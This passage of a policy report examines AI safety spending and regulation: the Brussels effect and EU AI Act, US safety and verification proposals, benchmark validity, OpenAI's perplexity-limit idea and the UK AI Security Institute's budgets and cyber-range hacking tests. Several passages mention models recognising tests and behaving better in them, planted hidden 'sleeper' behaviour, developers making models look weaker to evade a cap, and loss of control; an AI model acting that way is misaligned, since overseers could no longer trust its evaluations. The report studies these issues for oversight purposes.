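A brand works only if buyers want safety. A law can work even if they don't, provided that the market is too big for sellers to abandon. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in the 1990s. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers that wanted to sell there had to meet them. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU does the same to the whole world, and *Exporting Standards* (2014) explains how:

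1. A large market adopts a strict rule.
2. Foreign companies comply, because leaving would cost them more.
3. They find it cheaper to make one strict version of the product than two versions, so they sell the strict one everywhere.
4. Having paid to comply, they lobby their own governments to impose the rule on domestic competitors that don't export.

The third step, the de facto Brussels effect, does not require any foreign government to act. The fourth leads to the de jure effect, in which other countries change their laws.

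Bradford's conditions explain why this often fails. The regulator needs enough expertise and power to enforce its rules, which must be stricter than those elsewhere. It also has to regulate something that can't easily move. A bank can shift its trading to another country, but Europe's consumers stay where they are. Finally, maintaining a separate version for other markets must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere. Suppose a company sells €400 million of software outside Europe, and complying costs 5 percent of sales. Selling the compliant version there would cost it an extra €20 million. The company would do so if a second, laxer version cost €30 million to maintain, but would sell the strict version only in Europe if the second one cost €10 million.

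Most of the evidence comes from cars. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) examined 129 countries and concluded that emission standards spread because countries wanted to stay competitive as exporters. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to strict markets tended to have stricter standards at home. But the effect seems narrow. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) looked at spending on pollution control across American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played a minor role at best.

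In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied the theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They tentatively expected both effects for parts of it. They thought companies would probably also sell compliant medical devices and worker-management software outside Europe, and would keep the same risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity everywhere. They expected less from rules on credit-scoring or government systems, which companies tend to build for one country, and from chatbot labels, which companies can switch off elsewhere.

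They estimated that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the world's AI market, but the Commission expected to class only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems sold in the EU as "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties. If those systems are of average value, the strictest rules directly cover about 1 to 2 percent of the world market.

The EU later added rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and these rules should spread more easily beyond Europe. A developer is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe, and once it has tested a model for dangerous abilities, users everywhere benefit. But a developer can still keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld new models that could process images, blaming unpredictable European regulation.

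The two halves of Europe's plan also conflict. A brand helps European companies only if their rivals lack it. If the Brussels effect works, American and Chinese companies meet the same standard, and the brand no longer sets European ones apart. Smuha recounts that respondents to the public consultation on the guidelines found trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow and wanted the same principles to cover all AI in Europe, wherever it came from. Such broad coverage is better for Europeans' safety, but it gives up most of the competitive advantage.

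### Buyers, sellers and imitators

There is little evidence that buyers pay more for safer AI. Siegmann and Anderljung thought customers might take compliance with European rules as a sign of quality, but also that people outside Europe might see compliant products as slower or less capable. They did not measure either effect. In a 2022 choice experiment on personal AI assistants, Pascal König and colleagues found that Germans would pay more for a transparent assistant, but not for one that used less energy. The purchases were hypothetical, and a transparent assistant isn't necessarily a safe one. The result fits the idea that people pay more for benefits they notice themselves than for benefits to others.

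European companies have not gained much either. When former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published his report on why the EU's economy was falling behind, in September 2024, American companies were receiving 61 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups and European companies 6 percent. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, cites a June 2026 Commission report that lists the EU's five largest cloud providers, all American, and predicts that European businesses and governments will keep relying on American AI. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, has not kept up with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

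Safety may still have commercial value, because European developers had other disadvantages. They had less capital, and electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. Most of the AI Act's requirements were not yet in force, so companies had no certificate to advertise. Anthropic has built a large business with a reputation for safety, though customers may choose its models for other reasons. European leaders now worry more about whether a foreign government could cut off their access to AI, and a local company could sell protection against that without being safer.

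Some governments have copied the EU's rules. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does for high-risk ones, but its largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it a year later. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that smaller countries and perhaps American states would imitate the EU, but that the US federal government would not. They also caution against reading much into such copying, since more than a dozen countries imitated a 1985 EU directive on liability for defective products that had led to few lawsuits even in Europe.

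So Europe's rivals have not closely matched it. The best evidence of a wider effect is the voluntary code the EU issued in 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. But the three full signatories had already published safety policies of the kind the code requires, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety work resulted from it.

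### Stars for cars

Car buyers once had the same problem as AI buyers. They could compare price, speed and colour but not crash safety, so carmakers gained little by making cars safer. The American government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. In Europe, a group of governments and motoring and consumer organisations started Euro NCAP, which released its first results in 1997. It crashes each model the same way, measures the forces on the dummies and turns the results into a star rating.

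Carmakers complained that the first tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but Volvo did so within months. The Rover 100, an old design, got one star, and Rover stopped making it that year. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall studied Swedish accidents and found that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer, judged by serious and fatal injuries, than cars with two stars or no rating.

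A star rating for AI would be harder to get right than one for cars. Researchers could compare crash tests with thousands of real crashes, but the worst AI accidents have not happened yet. A car stays much the same for years, while a developer can change a model every few weeks and customers can connect it to tools that nobody tested. Crash protection also benefits the buyer, whereas many of the most serious risks from AI fall mostly on other people.

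Exhaust tests also show how a rating can fail. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Unlike a car's frame in a crash test, some AI models now recognise when they are being tested, although nobody programmed them to.

The AI Act doesn't give buyers a star rating to compare the safety of AI systems. A high-risk system that complies gets the CE mark, which also appears on toys and toasters in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung explain that under the original proposal, most developers of high-risk systems could award themselves the mark after an internal check. Every legal product in the category has it, so buyers can't use it to identify the safest one, and a company earns nothing by exceeding the minimum. Outsiders therefore have to rely on regulators to distinguish real safety from relabelling.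 The Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people for this. Enforcement of Europe's privacy law is a discouraging precedent. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that by 2021, 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, were still unresolved.

### Thirty billion euros for computing

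The Draghi report turned EU policy towards competitiveness. It blamed overlapping and inconsistent rules, among other things, for holding back European technology companies. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and two months later the Commission proposed one. The start date for most of those rules would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the date for rules on AI inside products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought these high-risk requirements were the most likely to spread.

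The Commission kept its authority over the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers matter more for the risk of a catastrophe than the postponed rules do.

Three days before they took effect, the Commission invited companies to bid for seven "gigafactories", computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. McNeil reports that it is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Together the centres would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of AI data centres. Stan points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) that only about €1 billion of the money is committed and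 that the chips are American. *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes a broader plan for catching up with the United States and China, which the Commission received in November.

The EU publishes no comparable total for AI safety, but the known amounts are small. In 2025 its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, offered contractors up to €9.08 million to help it test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That is less than a thousandth of the public money on offer for gigafactories. Enforcement is also cheap. If every member state hired 25 people and the AI Office kept the roughly 125 it had in 2025, the total would be 800. At €100,000 each, they would cost €80 million a year, so €10 billion would cover them for 125 years.

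This comparison is a little unfair, since computing centres are a one-off expense and the EU also funds research on trustworthy AI. More importantly, regulation makes companies pay for safety. The Commission estimated that complying with the Act would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 percent. The Commission called its own estimate a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies had not already taken any of the required steps. Nobody seems to have measured how much the Act makes companies spend beyond what they would have spent anyway, and some of that extra money will go on paperwork.

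Europe's rules do not appear to have slowed the capability race, and Europe is now spending heavily to join it. The gigafactories could also serve safety research, since testing and alignment work need chips. If the Commission reserved 1 percent of their capacity for safety researchers, that share would be worth about €300 million of a €30 billion investment, more than thirty times the value of the AI Office's testing contracts.

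## Proposals for national safety and verification programmes

Europe left companies to pay for most of its safety effort. Several American think tanks and researchers want their government to fund safety work, and argue that this would help the United States lead in AI. Their cheapest programme would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the most expensive would cost billions, much of it for building more powerful AI.

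### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) has the boldest plan. The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and collaborate on safety research. It would build high-security data centres with no connection to outside networks, let academics study large models, and train models for its own use. Companies could continue low-risk work as before, but to build a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, they would have to accept safety tests and outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only in the government's data centres.

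The essay estimates that its proposal would cost several billion dollars, compared with $24 billion in today's money for the original Manhattan Project. That would pay to train models far more powerful than companies could afford at the time, including some that might be dangerous. The government would then learn what such models can do years before anyone sold them, and might detect a hostile one while it was still confined to a laboratory.

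In this report's terms, that is capability spending with safety research attached. The proposal also assumes that discoveries would stay in the laboratory. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI revealed little about how its first reasoning model worked, but competitors redirected their efforts once they saw that it worked. A government model could have the same effect if competitors learned of it. The price of several billion dollars is also out of date. It was at least ten times the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost, $200 million, but companies now spend far more on training their best models, so the same lead would cost far more.

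An Apollo programme for AI could pursue capability rather than safety. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan-style project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). An article in Lawfare replied in April 2025 that Apollo would be a better model because it involved more of society, but the proposed goal was still American leadership in AGI.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) assess the risks of a US national AI project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high, and the risk of misuse as low because the government would keep its models from spreading. The project they assess would seek American control over AI worldwide. The Foundation for American Innovation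 did not propose this, but a later administration could use the same data centres and staff to pursue it.

### Smaller programmes

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned) and robustness against attack. Its reason was that armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The plan did not set a budget. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Britain announced similar funding a week later, which is too soon to have been a response.

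Other proposals include cost estimates. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the Institute for Progress, proposes a $250 million pilot to find models with hidden behaviour, such as a model that works normally until it suddenly refuses requests or targets allies. One set of teams would test whether attackers could plant such behaviour through a lab's training, and another would assess the tools for preventing it. A version costing several billion dollars could follow. The Institute for Progress also estimates that the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), needs at least $84 million a year for its tasks under the Action Plan, compared with its operating budget of $15 million.

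The New Lines Institute (2026) calls for $1.5 billion over five years for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. It argues that current machine learning is not reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI and having it fund research on alignment, control and security, partly to maintain American technological leadership.

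These are small sums by the industry's standards. Even if the whole sleeper-agent pilot were funded in a single year, that year's total for the pilot, CAISI's full budget and the neuro-symbolic programme would be $634 million. American companies invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which argues that commercial incentives still leave some kinds of research underfunded. For the federal government, however, $634 million would be a large increase. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts its non-defence spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, a fifth of what a national commission had recommended in 2021. Safety has had a small share of such money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an older analysis of the National Science Foundation's AI grants, found that about 6 percent went to robustness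 and 2 percent to interpretability.

### Why a state would want to lead

Most of these proposals present sales or protection as the reward for safety. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect that leading in safety will make American products more appealing abroad, particularly if the United States shares what it learns. These arguments have the same weakness as Europe's, since there is little evidence that buyers pay more for safer AI.

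A better argument for national safety programmes is that they protect the country itself. As president of the research organisation RAND, Jason Matheny told a House committee that a major AI accident in the United States could erase the country's lead, much as accidents set back nuclear power. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, argues that countries will have to live with AI accidents, and that even a modest advantage in coping with them could compound. For example, suppose AI would add 5 percent a year to two equal economies, but accidents reduce that growth by 1 percentage point in the first and 2 in the second. After 20 years the first economy would be about 21 percent larger than the second. A government could want that advantage even if nobody admired its safety record. But much of the spending would go on backup systems and emergency planning,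 which do nothing to align a frontier model.

Arbel and Tokson would make safety part of the definition of American leadership, but they want ordinary cost-benefit regulation and don't propose a safety programme or a budget. They think a lasting lead depends on chip design, data centres and electricity, so most of the public money might go to capability even under their definition.

### Verification as a national asset

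A government can promise to train its models carefully, but a rival has no reason to believe it without some way to check. Suppose a state assigns a value of 10 to both sides pausing, 8 to racing while its rival pauses, 4 to both sides racing, and 0 to pausing while its rival secretly races. It should pause only if it is at least two thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose also that inspectors would catch 90 percent of cheating, early enough for the state to resume racing and reach an outcome it values at 3. Then it needs to be only 39 percent sure that its rival will pause. The rival makes the same calculation, so a state benefits from being easy to inspect as well as from being good at inspecting.

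Brundage and Werner recommend the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they didn't ratify it for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the 1988 experiment, scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments then agreed on inspection rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

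Brundage and Werner expect countries to check each other on AI mainly by tracking computing power. One method is to have a server at a known location send a signal to a chip and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels at most 600 kilometres in two milliseconds, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is no more than 600 kilometres from the server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install.

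Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model being trained. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of it to check whether the fingerprints matched. The method is still at the research stage. It requires hardware that owners can't tamper with, and the millions of chips already in use were not designed for it.

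Methods for inspecting data centres are more mature, at least for counting chips. Satellites can spot large sites by their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, and inspectors could count the chips inside with existing methods. Without also seeing trade secrets, they would struggle to tell whether those chips were training a new model or serving customers. Counting also works only while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, and Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

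Independent testing is already routine, but it can only show that a model is able to do something dangerous, not that it is unable to. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Even that limit assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

Testers also need independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by developers or testers they choose. This overlooks testing by government institutes, but it describes most private audits. The proposed federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to companies, and pay them from voluntary company fees. Because joining is optional, the most careless developers could stay out.

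A country that leads in verification has to share its methods, because a rival won't trust equipment it can't examine. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking. The main benefit of leading is therefore influence over what future agreements measure. Methods that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else would be especially valuable, since Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that learning a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous.

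Barnett and Scher want countries to build the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development if governments decide to. They call this an Off Switch. Governments that disagree about whether to halt could still agree to build it. It would take years to develop, so starting only once everyone wants a halt could be too late.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Governments would need a way to tell whether spending on safety had improved it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure something other than capability.

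They first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, using 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 4.58 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

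The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100 percent means they are in reverse order. The researchers called anything below 40 percent low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

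| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
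| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. Most results were similar when Ren and colleagues used the computing power used in training instead of the capability score. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model.

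Small differences in how researchers measure a property can change the result. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, also penalizes uncertainty, so it gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation.

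Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because more capable models may really have fewer accidents. In that case the benchmark is measuring a real improvement, though not one that needed a safety programme. Several of the 26 models came from the same families, so the sample is less varied than it looks, and all of the models are now old. The study's conclusion that alignment theory is counterproductive goes beyond this evidence, because its alignment benchmarks measured whether people liked a model's answers. Few alignment researchers would accept that as a measure of whether the model is safe.

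The study also left out interpretability and hidden triggers because neither had well-established benchmarks. It therefore can't show whether the Action Plan or the sleeper-agent pilot, which would work on those topics, would be good value.

Later research supports the main point. In 2025 Ren and others published a benchmark called MASK, which first measures what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs, but they weren't more honest. A benchmark that once measured safety could also start to track capability if more capable models are better at recognising tests and behaving well in them.

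Officials can use these results to judge spending on a safety programme. If a programme reports that models' scores on a safety benchmark rose by 10 points, but the trend across models implies that their greater capability alone would have added 9, at most one point is evidence that the programme worked. A better test is to apply the new method to one of two identical models, then compare their safety and capability. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, so funders should make them a condition of the grant.

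By this standard, the sleeper-agent pilot would be fairly easy to judge. One team could plant hidden behaviour in a model and another could try to find it, and the second team's success rate wouldn't depend on building a bigger model. The neuro-symbolic programme belongs on the separate line for dual-use spending, since customers would pay for reliability anyway. Building models beyond the frontier, as the Foundation for American Innovation suggests, is capability spending even if safety researchers are the first to use them.

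### Does talk of a race do harm?

Some critics think using rivalry to justify safety spending is a mistake, because the idea of a race is part of the problem. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the idea can be self-fulfilling. When one country invests more because it believes it is in a race, its rival sees a threat and does the same, which seems to confirm the original belief.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. This belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, if regulation slows innovation, and if speed improves security overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. His case against the second is weaker, because much of the research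 he cites concerns environmental regulation.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) examine how the race affects the meaning of safety. Even during the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI has no such agreed limits, and that developers use fears of China and of speculative catastrophes to set looser ones themselves. They also say that people in AI confuse safety with alignment or capability. Ren and colleagues' results partly support this second criticism, but neither criticism shows that the catastrophes are unlikely.

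Brundage and Werner respond to the broader criticism by recommending competition and cooperation at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union competed throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control agreements, and the United States brought other countries into its space projects through bodies such as the satellite organisation Intelsat. Rivalry also wins votes for budgets, as it did for Apollo, and an administration whose Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" is more likely to fund safety if doing so seems to help America win.

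The critics are more convincing about safety rules than about safety research. A race gives officials a reason to weaken rules, but an American interpretability laboratory doesn't threaten China, so it gives Beijing little reason to speed up its own AI development. A secret government project to train the world's most powerful models would give Beijing more reason to do so, even if Washington called it a safety programme. A government can promise safety research while calling for less regulation, as the Action Plan did.

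### Limits on capability

None of these programmes would directly slow the capability race, but a proposal from OpenAI might. On 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

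OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure about a week earlier and published the company's own results. Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

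*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki accepting that OpenAI's disclosure gives competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Anthropic matched the disclosure on 4 December by publishing its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a rare case of rivals competing to be open.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but said perplexity would make a poor limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants, and perplexity measured after pretraining doesn't reflect it at all.

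Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best such models did overall. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

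Cheating would also be easier under a perplexity limit than on most benchmarks, because a developer would gain by making its model look worse than it is, and anyone can make a model predict text badly. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Inspectors would need to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company had trained and used. One way they might eventually do this is by matching fingerprints from the chips to a record of the training run.

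## Britain's AI Security Institute and the institutes that followed

Most of the American programmes above are still proposals, but Britain has had a government safety institute since 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that the government announced that April, with £100 million to help Britain develop and adopt large AI models of its own. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about the race to build such models, became the taskforce's chair in June, and it turned to studying the risks of models built by others. Money that ministers had announced largely for capability therefore went to safety.

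Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to be first in AI safety. In June 2023 he said that the country should become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and in October he boasted that no other country was spending as much on AI safety. A week later he hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of testing advanced models, doing research and sharing what it learned, but did not make it a regulator.

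Britain had no comparable safety budget before 2023, so this spending was almost certainly additional. Prestige was probably one motive, though the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also warned Sunak that spring.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also expected the institute to help the economy. In the announcement, which the defence industry body ADS Group reposted as *UK AI Security Institute established*, it promised that the institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption. In a statement to Parliament, the Department for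 Science, Innovation and Technology called on democracies to rally and "maintain our leadership in AI", a broader aim than the leadership in safety that Sunak had wanted.

AI Now, the research institute where Khlaaf and Myers West work, objected to the renamed institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it saw as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. The renamed institute has continued to study whether people can control advanced AI, though others feared it would stop. Five months after changing its name, it launched a fund for alignment research, and its most prominent warning since then has been about loss of control.

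The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to its website, it aims to build "the world's leading understanding of advanced AI risks and solutions".

### A hacking test for two OpenAI models

The institute tests many leading models before their release and tells the developers and the government what it finds. It measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company with weak defences. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency.

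The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the hardest range so far. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and could do so in about five hours. The institute put the median cost of a run at $168.

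An ordinary criminal might not get the same results. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. The true success rate could also be as low as about 78 percent, even though the models succeeded in all 12 runs. But chance cannot explain the jump from no successes in one generation of models to success in every run in the next.

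The test was valuable partly because OpenAI didn't run it. OpenAI had given both models its "Critical" rating for hacking ability, and the institute found that its own results supported it. No ranking of laws or budgets can provide this kind of verification. The test also had a practical use in Britain, where the NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

However, the test measured capability with the safeguards off, so it could not show how well they work for the public, which is what a customer or a foreign government would most like to know. It also did not delay the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had already released when the institute published the result. Only eight months after a model first completed a much easier range, this one is no longer hard enough to tell the best models apart, so the institute will have to keep building harder ones.

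### The Alignment Project

Testing can reveal a danger but doesn't remove it. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on making advanced AI do what people intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, enough for some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). That averages about £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers could also get computing power, advice from the institute's scientists and, if their work had commercial potential, private investment.

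The funders include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the growth since the launch. Some of that growth may not be new money for alignment research, because a company might have given the same amount to researchers anyway. The companies also need the results, and would have to pay for such research themselves if nobody else did.

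Canada and Australia paid into a fund that British ministers present as proof that Britain leads, though they could have spent the money on programmes of their own. Their decision makes more sense if they mainly wanted the research, rather than prestige, and thought the British institute was best placed to choose what to fund.

The same press release promised a second round of grants in summer 2026. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to make other academic grants. Ministers had described the project as the institute's flagship. A second round would probably have brought less attention than the first, as happened with Apollo's later missions.

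### What the October 2026 money buys

The government's largest announcement came just before the Budget in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security measures worth a total of £415 million.

| Measure | Amount | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | 40% | A new laboratory (£100m), and disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65m) |
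| AI Security Institute | £120m | 29% | Testing and studying AI, and developing technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | 17% | Using AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | 14% | Using AI agents for cyber defence, including £25m for British companies |

Only the institute's 29 percent pays for work on AI systems themselves. The rest mostly funds the use of AI to defend the country, and none of it would help anyone control a model that had escaped. Some of it is still safety spending in a broad sense, since AI makes hacking easier and may help people design pathogens, and the money could help hospitals withstand AI-run cyberattacks and produce new medicines. But the medicines would be just as useful against a natural epidemic, and the £25 million for British companies is also industrial policy.

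The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, nevertheless said that the biosecurity laboratory would ensure that "Britain leads the world in AI safety and security". A laboratory that uses AI to detect diseases may be an excellent idea, but it is mainly an application of AI. If Britain had signed a pledge like Mission Innovation, officials would be tempted to report the full £165 million as AI safety spending.

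The totals vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million for security, two thirds of the £621 million in itemised AI spending. On Budget day, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the total at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) claimed £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's £120 million is 29 percent of the £415 million and 24 percent of the £500 million. It would come to £40 million a year over three years, but the Treasury did not specify how many years it would cover, so it is hard to compare with other countries' budgets.

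The government might have adopted the security measures even without a rival. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, points out that the announcement followed a week in which software flaws had forced government websites across Europe offline. Narayan had just revealed that AI had found 500 previously unknown security holes in public-sector systems. These problems were good reason to buy better defences, whatever anyone else was doing.

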